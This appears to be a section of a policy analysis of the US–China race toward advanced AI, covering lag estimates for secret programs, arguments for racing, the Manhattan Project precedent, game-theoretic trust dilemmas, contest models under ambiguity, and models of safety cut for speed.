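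The internal lag is 8.5 months if the public lag is 6 months, the American delay is 3.5 and the Chinese delay is 1. It ranges from 2 to 14 months if the public lag varies from 4 to 8 months, the American delay from 2 to 7 and the Chinese delay from 1 to 4. Chinese planners face the same uncertainty. If an American laboratory kept its best model internal for a year, the central figure would double to 17 months, but public test results would stay the same.

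### How far a secret program could get

The 2 to 14 months apply to laboratories with about as much compute as Moonshot seems to have used. A secret state program might have more. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might plausibly hide a cluster of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, which is about nine times what K3 seems to have needed.

To convert that advantage into months, suppose that frontier methods improve fourfold a year and that the leading laboratories also use four times as much compute each year. Their effective compute then grows sixteenfold a year, so a ninefold increase is worth about nine and a half months. If their compute only doubled each year, it would be worth nearly 13 months. Both figures are optimistic for the secret program. To achieve either, it would have to find enough training data and get a cluster that fails every half hour to work on the first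 or second try.

Subtracting nine and a half months from the central lag of eight and a half puts a successful secret program about level with the best American internal models. The evidence therefore allows anything from 14 months behind to roughly level. The longer half of that range is more likely, because a shorter lag would require a very large secret that nobody has leaked. A planner who chose the most unfavorable value every time (the shortest public lag, the shortest American delay, the longest Chinese delay and a perfectly hidden cluster) would put the secret program seven or eight months ahead. Stolen model weights could also bring a rival level overnight, even without a secret program.

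Leaving theft aside, the result depends most on how many chips a state could put on one secret training run. At these growth rates, a tenfold change in that number shifts the result by about ten months, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest estimates of the public lag. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the same secret program would be about nine months behind.

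## The argument that a rival will build it anyway

If a secret Chinese program might be level with the best American models, Washington has reason to worry, but not yet a reason to build faster. People who think it does often say "if we don't, they will", which compresses four premises into one sentence:

1. The rival is able to build the technology.
2. The rival will go ahead whatever we do.
3. The rival's winning would be worse than our winning.
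4. Our racing improves the outcome.

A belief in hidden capability supports the first premise but can't support the second. Undeclared chips would show that China could build a dangerous system soon, but not that it would continue if the United States slowed down. Even proof of a secret crash program wouldn't show that, because Chinese leaders might have started it in response to an American one. Hidden capability also weakens the fourth premise, because racing is less likely to produce a comfortable lead over a rival that is already equally capable.

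### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and might even let a country find and disable another's nuclear forces.

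Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He wrote that he did not know the intentions of China's leaders, but cited their record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. He expected them to take notice as AI companies grew. He concluded that Americans should "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

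Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He doubted that a treaty would hold. When the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. But if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country could win by cheating with a secret crash program. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

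Marc Andreessen reached the same conclusion in 2023 from nearly the opposite view of the technology. In passages quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he compared AI to a toaster, which will not decide to burn the house down, and said the real danger was China using AI to control its population and spreading that system abroad. According to Fortune (2023), he ended with "We win, they lose". If AI is harmless in itself, moving fast carries little risk, but coming second is also less disastrous. Aschenbrenner accepts that a country can fall behind in one or two ordinary military technologies and still keep the balance of power.

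Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, put it more briefly in Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025): "We must win." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a narrower argument in September 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defenses against other AI, but he calls racing at all costs absurd. His argument depends only on the premise that somebody will have dangerous AI, whether or not China is racing.

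### Testing the premises

The premise that China can compete doesn't depend on hidden chips. China's public models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months, and several Chinese companies have obtained Blackwell chips. But if China's main route to superintelligence is theft, as Aschenbrenner feared, its ability to compete depends partly on American progress, because a faster American program gives thieves more to take. For this reason, he wanted the laboratories to improve their security immediately.

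The premise that China will go ahead regardless is much weaker, partly because it can mean two things. China will almost certainly keep developing AI, but it is unknown whether it would run a crash program for superintelligence if the United States did not. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that the Communist Party had not stated a clear view and seemed mostly interested in particular applications of AI. This is only modest evidence against a crash program, since a government racing in secret would also keep quiet.

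The premise needs evidence of how a rival behaves when the other side stops. One uncomfortable example is the Soviet Union, which built the largest biological weapons program in history after President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, attributes this at least partly to a Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the treaty. An advocate of racing can fairly say that American restraint failed, though there were no inspections and the Soviet Union was making its own worst-case assumption.

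Most people in democracies would find a Chinese victory worse than an American one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, share that preference but think advocates overstate the difference. A system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat opponents at home, so the few people who controlled it would be well placed to seize power. American courts and elections make that less likely at the start, though perhaps not for long. If nobody can control the system, it hardly matters who built it. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

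Whether racing improves the outcome depends on the other premises and on how speed affects safety. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States considers equally disastrous. A government concerned only with its own survival would build one. But it would hold back if haste raised the American risk from 10% to 25%, or if an agreement not to build cut the chance of a Chinese system from 20% to 5%. Anyone who argues that China will go ahead regardless is assuming that nothing the United States does can reduce the 20% chance.

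### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of the argument, because American scientists started work on it largely out of fear that Germany would build one, and they later learned how far Germany had got.

Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet for years. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Szilard had good reason for alarm. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium the previous December, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. It had also stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The German army did begin a uranium project that year.

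In June 1942, however, German leaders decided against a full bomb program. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons: a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war; the armaments industry needed the materials and workers; and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that the reaction would stay under control. So for most of the Manhattan Project, the United States was racing against a full bomb program that Germany had decided not to pursue.

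General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, described a nearly pure worst-case assumption in his 1962 memoir. He wrote that until he had positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry. But he also tested that assumption by sending the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies across Europe in search of German atomic research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The following April, the team found a small experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, but it had never sustained a chain reaction.

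Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late in 1944 he heard that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left in December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit on grounds of conscience.

Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat recalled that many colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and that others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. He also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The government had spent most of an eventual two billion dollars, and officials expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. By the time the original reason for the project disappeared, people had several other reasons to continue it. In July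 1945, three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned the president to restrict the bomb's use, reminding him that they had meant it as a defense against Germany.

Defenders of the project reply that the fear was reasonable given what people knew, and for the early years they are right. A Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so terrible that even a 10% chance of one justified a large effort. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, but said the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification. The fear justifies starting in 1941 much better than it justifies continuing in 1945, after Alsos had removed it.

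It is harder to say how much harm the scientists' advocacy did. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that it brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That estimate is a guess, since British scientists had independently judged a bomb feasible in 1941. But Stalin ordered his crash program only after Hiroshima, so the American project did help to create a nuclear rival.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

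Whether two rivals are stuck in a race depends on what each would do if the other stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The numbers below are our payoffs, and the rival faces the same choice.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 12 | 1 |

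In a trust dilemma, racing is best only if the rival races. This table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

The two cases differ only in the value of racing alone. If racing while the rival has stopped is worth 12, neither side can believe the other's promise to stop. If it is worth 2, both sides can hold back indefinitely, because neither gains by breaking the agreement. But they can also both race indefinitely if neither trusts the other.

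In the trust dilemma, holding back is better than racing if the chance *q* that the rival holds back is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is because holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A planner who assumes the worst sets *q* at zero and so races in both games.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the advocates' own assumptions make winning alone worth little. If superintelligence would let its owner disable a rival's nuclear forces, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the work was finished. Washington could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think that would probably fail. Or China might hold off from attacking because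 it expected to win, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

AI that gave one country a decisive lead would also be hard to control. It would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, which would leave safety researchers equally little time. The winners might also take power at home. Given these dangers, both countries should prefer that nobody builds such AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect, because the worse a race would be for both sides, the less trust each needs to hold back.

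That last step leaves out how bad it is to hold back while the rival races, which also affects how much trust is required. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, *q* has to exceed 86%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race between two superpowers would be nearly as bad as losing one, which would lower the figure again. The disagreement is then about whether being conquered is much worse than a race that may end in war or loss of control, which game theory can't settle.

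### Objections to the trust dilemma

Aschenbrenner's worry about secret crash programs, which he published before *The Manhattan Trap*, implies that a country gains a lot by racing while its rival holds back. That would be true if the winner could control what it built. Andreessen, who sees little danger in AI itself, would presumably agree. Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap because it assumes that both governments are rational and understand the risks. If one country's leaders think superintelligence is easy to control, they will race even if their rival has stopped. The other country then does best to race too, however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

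Inspection is another difficulty. Katzke and Futerman cite Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need enormous, distinctive data centers. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" where monitoring would expose too many military and economic secrets, and propose that leading states and companies agree on standards to make military systems recognizable. Events since 2024 favor this more pessimistic view, because the companies closest to superintelligence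 are building it in the data centers that serve their customers, and an inspector would have trouble finding a separate project to forbid.

The political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that advanced AI would let any country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, losing the race is less catastrophic than Aschenbrenner fears, but a rival also has less reason to attack the leader, which removes one of Katzke and Futerman's main reasons for restraint. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain this ability could still start a war.

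Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that a faster, more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows what rivals have. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, and a government that fears losing has good reason to be secretive.

### What company leaders said in 2026

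At the annual meeting in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Asked on another panel whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer Hassabis's slower forecast for human-level AI, five to ten years, to his own of one or two. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, he replied that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He proposed to stop selling chips to China, which would leave the competition between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the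 two of them could work it out. Amodei thus accepted that China would go ahead regardless and wanted to limit its ability to do so. The plan fails if China has enough hidden or homemade chips to stay close.

Hassabis's answer, if he meant it, fits a trust dilemma. Transformer and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if everyone else stopped. Hassabis risked little by giving his answer, though, since nobody expected every country to join.

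Calls for coordination grew in 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed a global agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

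On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for pacing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the opposite advice, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

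Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. That reaction is poor evidence that China would refuse to slow down, because the essay paired slower development with measures to hold China back. The state-run Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the American companies of trying to preserve their dominance while they kept adding computing power and releasing models.

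Some American critics were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A leading company does gain if everyone slows down equally, but it can also slow down first with the least risk, which is how Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead.

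In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. This is a more defensible use of the idea that others will build it anyway, because it gives a careful company a reason to take part but no reason to hurry. The same month, Anthropic released the top-ranked Claude Fable 5.2. The release didn't contradict Amodei, who had asked for slower progress rather than a halt, but a rival could not tell from it whether Anthropic had slowed down.

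## Assuming the strongest possible rival in contest models

In the models economists call contests, rivals spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Patent races, election campaigns and wars roughly fit this description, and so does the race to build more capable AI. In the simplest contest, a competitor seeking the largest expected gain, net of effort, should respond to a stronger rival with more effort only up to a point, and beyond that point it should cut back. This result limits when advocates of racing are right in their usual assumption that a stronger rival calls for more effort.

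### The best effort against a known rival

The standard version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two players compete for a prize worth V. One spends effort x and the other spends y, in the same units as the prize. Each player's chance of winning is its share of the total, as in a raffle where every unit of effort buys one ticket. The first player's average payoff is

Vx / (x + y) − x.

One more unit of effort adds about Vy / (x + y)² to the expected winnings and costs 1, so the player should keep spending until the two are equal. That gives a best effort of

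x = √(Vy) − y,

or nothing at all if the rival spends V or more. For a prize of 100:

| Rival's effort | Best effort | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The effort that serves a player best is highest when the rival spends a quarter of the prize's value, at which point both sides spend the same amount. Extra effort helps most in a close contest, because when one side is far ahead, more effort by either would probably not change who wins.

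### Ambiguity and the maxmin rule

A planner who worries about hidden capability doesn't know y, and often can't even assign probabilities to its possible values. Economists call this lack of known probabilities ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner, argued in 1961 that people treat it differently from ordinary risk, where the odds are known.

One urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another is known to hold half of each. If drawing a given color pays $100, many people would rather draw from the second urn, whichever color it is. No single estimate of the first urn's proportions can justify that preference for both colors, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance of being drawn from it.

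The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published the best-known rule for such choices in 1989. Their decision maker has a whole set C of probability distributions instead of one, works out the average result of each action under every distribution in C, and judges the action by the lowest of these averages. The maxmin rule is to choose the action f that gives

max over f of [ min over P in C of E_P u(f) ],

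where u(f) is the value of the action's result and E_P is its average under the distribution P. Someone who thinks that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red would value each bet at $30. Half a share in both bets pays $50 for certain, so that person would rather have the mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler made this liking for hedges one of their axioms, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the full list behaves as if following the rule with some set C.

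How cautious the rule is depends entirely on C. In the contest, suppose the player knows only that the rival's effort lies between 9 and 64, and C includes every distribution over that range. Whatever the player does, their average payoff is lowest against a rival whose effort is certain to be 64, so they make the worst-case assumption and choose 16. But if the evidence limits the chance of an effort of 64 to 40%, and the rival's effort is otherwise 9, the same rule gives an effort of about 20. A planner can therefore follow the maxmin rule and still use evidence to narrow C.

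Two other rules are less severe. Weighted pessimism, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Under minimax regret, the player works out how far each action could fall short of what would have been best had they known the truth, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose one plan earns 0 against a strong rival, 0 against a middling one and 10 against a weak one, and another earns 0, 10 and 10. The second plan does better against the middling rival and equally well against the others, but the rule ranks the two plans equally. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows that this follows from conditions that look harmless, such as that it doesn't matter which possibility brings which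 result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible, and takes this as a reason to always assign probabilities.

### When losing costs more than the effort

In the basic contest, then, assuming the strongest possible rival discourages spending. The player spends 16, although the best response would have been 21 against a rival at 9 and 25 against a rival at 25.

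Now suppose that the player also suffers a loss of 300 if the rival wins. The payoff becomes

100x / (x + y) − 300y / (x + y) − x = 400x / (x + y) − 300 − x.

Winning now brings 100 and also avoids a loss of 300, so apart from the fixed 300, this is a contest for a prize of 400. The best effort is √(400y) − y, which is 51 against a rival at 9 and 96 against a rival at 64. Assuming the stronger rival therefore nearly doubles the best effort, whereas it reduced effort in the first contest.

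| Rule, with the rival between 9 and 64 | Effort with no extra loss | Effort with a loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 16 | 96 |
| Weighted pessimism, half on each extreme | 20 | 70 |
| Minimax regret | 21 | 71 |

The player's optimal effort rises with the rival's strength up to a turning point of (V + loss) / 4, then falls. Without the loss, the turning point was 25, so a rival at 64 was far above it. With the loss, it is 100, and every rival the player considers possible is below it.

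If a government believes that losing the AI race would be the end of the country, the turning point is so high that no real rival could reach it. If the loss is 10,000, a hundred times the prize, the government's best effort is about 292 against a rival at 9 and 740 against a rival at 64. If a shortage of chips or power stations limits it to 200, it should put in all 200 in either case. The government can therefore justify an all-out effort even when the rival looks weak, and intelligence about hidden chips would hardly change its decision, much as the analysts' estimate stopped mattering under Cheney's one percent doctrine.

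How much a state would lose by coming second deserves at least as much scrutiny as how strong its rival is, and James Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power are a reason to assume a smaller loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this loss explicit in a model where two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. In the model, a smaller W, for example because the benefits spill over to the loser, makes it easier for a joint pause to last.

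The loss in these calculations has to come from the rival winning. An accident that would ruin both sides, whoever built the system, gives no such reason to hurry, and models that include a shared risk of disaster treat it separately.

### A rival that is stronger, and reacts

So far the rival's effort has been fixed. That is reasonable for chips the rival has already bought. But a rival with better methods can be strong without spending much, and it will adjust its spending to what it expects the other side to do.

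A contest model can represent a rival's strength by counting each unit of its effort θ times as much as the player's own. If both sides know θ and want the same prize of 100, each puts in 100θ / (1 + θ)² units of effort. That is 25 when they are equally strong, 16 when the rival is four times as strong and 9 when it is nine times as strong. The weaker side puts in less effort because it will probably lose, so the stronger side can put in less too. If both sides also fear a loss of 300 from defeat, their efforts are four times as large (100, 64 and 36) but still fall as the rival gets stronger.

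A loss that only the weaker side fears has a different effect. Suppose the weaker side has 400 at stake and its rival has 100. The weaker side then spends 64 against an equally strong rival, 100 against one four times as strong and about 85 against one nine times as strong. In general, its effort rises until the rival's advantage in strength equals its own advantage in stakes, and then falls. So a country has the most reason to respond to a stronger rival with more effort if it thinks defeat would destroy it while its rival only wants to win.

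In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) use a similar model for chess players who face a superstar, but make effort harder for the weaker player, who may choke under pressure. That player's effort can then rise with the star's ability only if the prize for beating the star is more than three times the star's own prize. Even if the prize is ten times as large, effort rises only until the star is about 1.8 times as strong as the weaker player.

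They also studied more than two million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019, with Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and Hou Yifan as the stars. Opponents made more mistakes than expected against the star, even in positions of similar complexity. In games against one another, the other players did better if the star was slightly ahead of them and worse if the star was far ahead. Mistakes are an imperfect measure of effort, though, since a nervous player can try harder and play worse. *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* found little robust evidence of such effects in professional golf and alpine skiing.

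The theory is also less settled than it looks. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, compared the common contest models and found that essentially only the raffle-style contest used here exactly fits the usual account, in which the weaker player gives up and the stronger one relaxes. In some of the others, the stronger player works harder as the gap widens, and total effort can rise.

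### Not knowing what rivals will do

Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, study uncertainty about a rival's strategy, meaning how much effort it will choose. Their players know what the prize is worth and how effort turns into a chance of winning, so nobody has hidden strength. They choose at the same time, and care only about their average winnings. Each has a best guess of the other's effort, y, but does not fully trust it, and so also considers the lowest and highest efforts the other might make. With two players, each one maximizes

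In a simple contest model, a player who invests x against a rival who invests y wins a prize worth V with probability x/(x + y). A player unsure of the rival's investment can put weight 1 − δ on its best estimate, y, weight δα on the highest possible level, y_max, and weight δ(1 − α) on the lowest, y_min. The player's expected payoff is then V × [(1 − δ) · x/(x + y) + δα · x/(x + y_max) + δ(1 − α) · x/(x + y_min)] − x. When δ and α both equal 1, the player assumes it faces the strongest possible rival.

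Here δ is the player's distrust of the best guess, and α is the player's pessimism. When α = 1, the player puts all of the weight δ on the worst case, and when α = 0, all of it on the best case. In equilibrium, the best guesses are correct.

When two players value the prize equally, this kind of ambiguity always lowers effort below V/4, whether the players are pessimists or optimists. With a prize of 100, possible efforts from 9 to 64, and δ = 0.5, two complete pessimists would each exert an effort of about 22 and two complete optimists about 23, compared with 25 if they trusted their guesses. Effort falls because pessimists give extra weight to a rival who is too far ahead to catch and optimists to one who is easy to beat, and an extra unit of effort doesn't look worthwhile against either.

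The result holds only if the range of possible efforts extends beyond the turning point, so it doesn't contradict the earlier example with a loss of 300. In that example, the strongest possible rival was at 64, below the turning point of 100.

Kelsey and Melkonyan also consider two evenly matched players, one of whom becomes less sure of the other's plans. Both then spend less, but the unsure player cuts back more, which gives the other an advantage. In this model a state gains by hiding its plans because doubt slows its rival down, whereas advocates of racing tend to expect doubt to make a rival speed up.

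With three or more players, optimism can raise effort. In Kelsey and Melkonyan's example, five players compete for a prize of 10. Without ambiguity, each would spend 1.6 and face four rivals who together spend 6.4, far past the turning point of 2.5. A player who imagines weaker rivals therefore sees the contest as closer and more worth the effort. If a player thinks each rival could spend anything from 0.5 to 20, ambiguity raises effort above 1.6 only when α is below 0.38.

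Whether optimists overspend also depends on the number of players. When the prize is 100 and each rival could spend between 5 and 100, fairly strong optimists (α = 0.1) overspend with 4 to 16 players, while milder ones (α = 0.4) do so only with 5 to 9. Several companies compete at the AI frontier, so a company in this model might overspend because it hopes its rivals are weak, and one that assumed the worst would spend less.

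### Not knowing how strong rivals are

*Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* (Stong, 2018) is closer to the case of hidden chips and unreleased models. Its players know how much they value the prize, but not how much their rivals value it or what it costs those rivals to compete. They think the rivals' values come from one of several possible distributions, and they follow the maxmin rule.

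In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins. Decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, is therefore extreme. Stong finds that more ambiguity makes weak players bid less and strong players bid more.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are two players whose values lie between 0 and 100. If every value is equally likely, a player with a value of 50 bids 12.5 in equilibrium and a player with a value of 100 bids 50. Now let the players consider it possible that high values are more common, so that the chance of a rival above 50 could be 75% instead of 50%.[^]

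## Hidden progress, safety and the decision to stop

AI developers can hurt each other through accidents as well as by winning, unlike competitors in a simple contest. A laboratory that tests less finishes sooner, but if its system causes a disaster, its rivals may suffer as much as it does. When a model of the race includes the choice of how much to test, each laboratory's beliefs about a rival's hidden progress affect how safely it works as well as how hard.

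### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later authors have built on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

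A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping every precaution, so when µ is 4, many leads are too large to overcome that way.

Suppose two teams each know both capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team must cut its safety to s − Δ to draw level. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The other team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 therefore leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

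A team that knows only its own capability, x, can't measure its lead. With two teams at full enmity, it chooses safety of x/2, up to a maximum of 1, because a strong team will probably win even if it is careful. If teams don't know even their own capability, they both choose µ/2, again up to 1. A laboratory could be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the remaining problems are.

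The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at full enmity:

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Learning the rival's position raises the danger in the last two rows because close races are more common than races between two weak teams. When µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the winner cuts safety only if both capabilities are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. When each team knows both capabilities, the winner cuts safety whenever the gap between them is less than 1, which happens 44% of the time.

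Less hostile teams can benefit from knowing each other's capabilities. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1, the risk is 42% if teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. But when skill matters more, with µ of 4, the risk is 12% if teams know both and 5% if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing where enmity is low and skill matters little, and more secrecy elsewhere, though they note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build enough trust for an agreement.

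These results only weakly support secrecy between real rivals. In this model, a team that can't see its rival's capability still knows the true range of capabilities and how likely each one is, and it never assumes that the rival is at the top of the range.

### When the better team can lose

A tiny lead guarantees victory in that model, which makes cutting corners unusually attractive in a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

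e^(m k₁) / (e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

If neither state knows either side's capability, or each knows only its own, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless the risk is zero anyway. When m is close to zero, cutting safety barely changes who wins, so neither state does it. If each state knows both capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher when the better performer always wins than when luck decides the race.

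Knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in highly decisive races, but it becomes safer when luck matters more. In the main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the change comes at m = 6. States that know they are level have the most to gain from a small cut in safety, but that gain shrinks quickly as luck matters more, so they soon restore their precautions. A state that sees only its own low capability expects a wider gap, so luck changes its calculation less and it stays reckless for longer.

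Even in the most decisive race, the information makes almost no difference at those values. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% whether states know both capabilities or only their own. With µ at 4 and the same enmity, the risk is about 21% if they know both and 7.5% if each knows only its own. The warning against learning too much about a rival therefore applies only when the race is decisive and skill matters a lot in the technology.

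Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for something that works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of work would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when its bombs would be ready. Frontier AI looks more like the bomb project in 1942 in that developers can expect more compute to improve a model, but a new method can still change who is ahead.

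The paper's historical cases illustrate the model better than they test it. South Africa, for example, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to rivals not knowing how far behind they were. But South Africa's neighbors had no nuclear programs with which they could have raced, even without the secrecy.

Danger also rises if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by running its own risky tests. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, they choose a level of safety 45% lower if both sides' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count, provided both levels are below the maximum.

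### Overestimating a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that overestimating a rival may lead a state to invest too much in speed, making the race more dangerous than if both sides knew the truth. They cite earlier research for this because no state in their own model holds a false belief.

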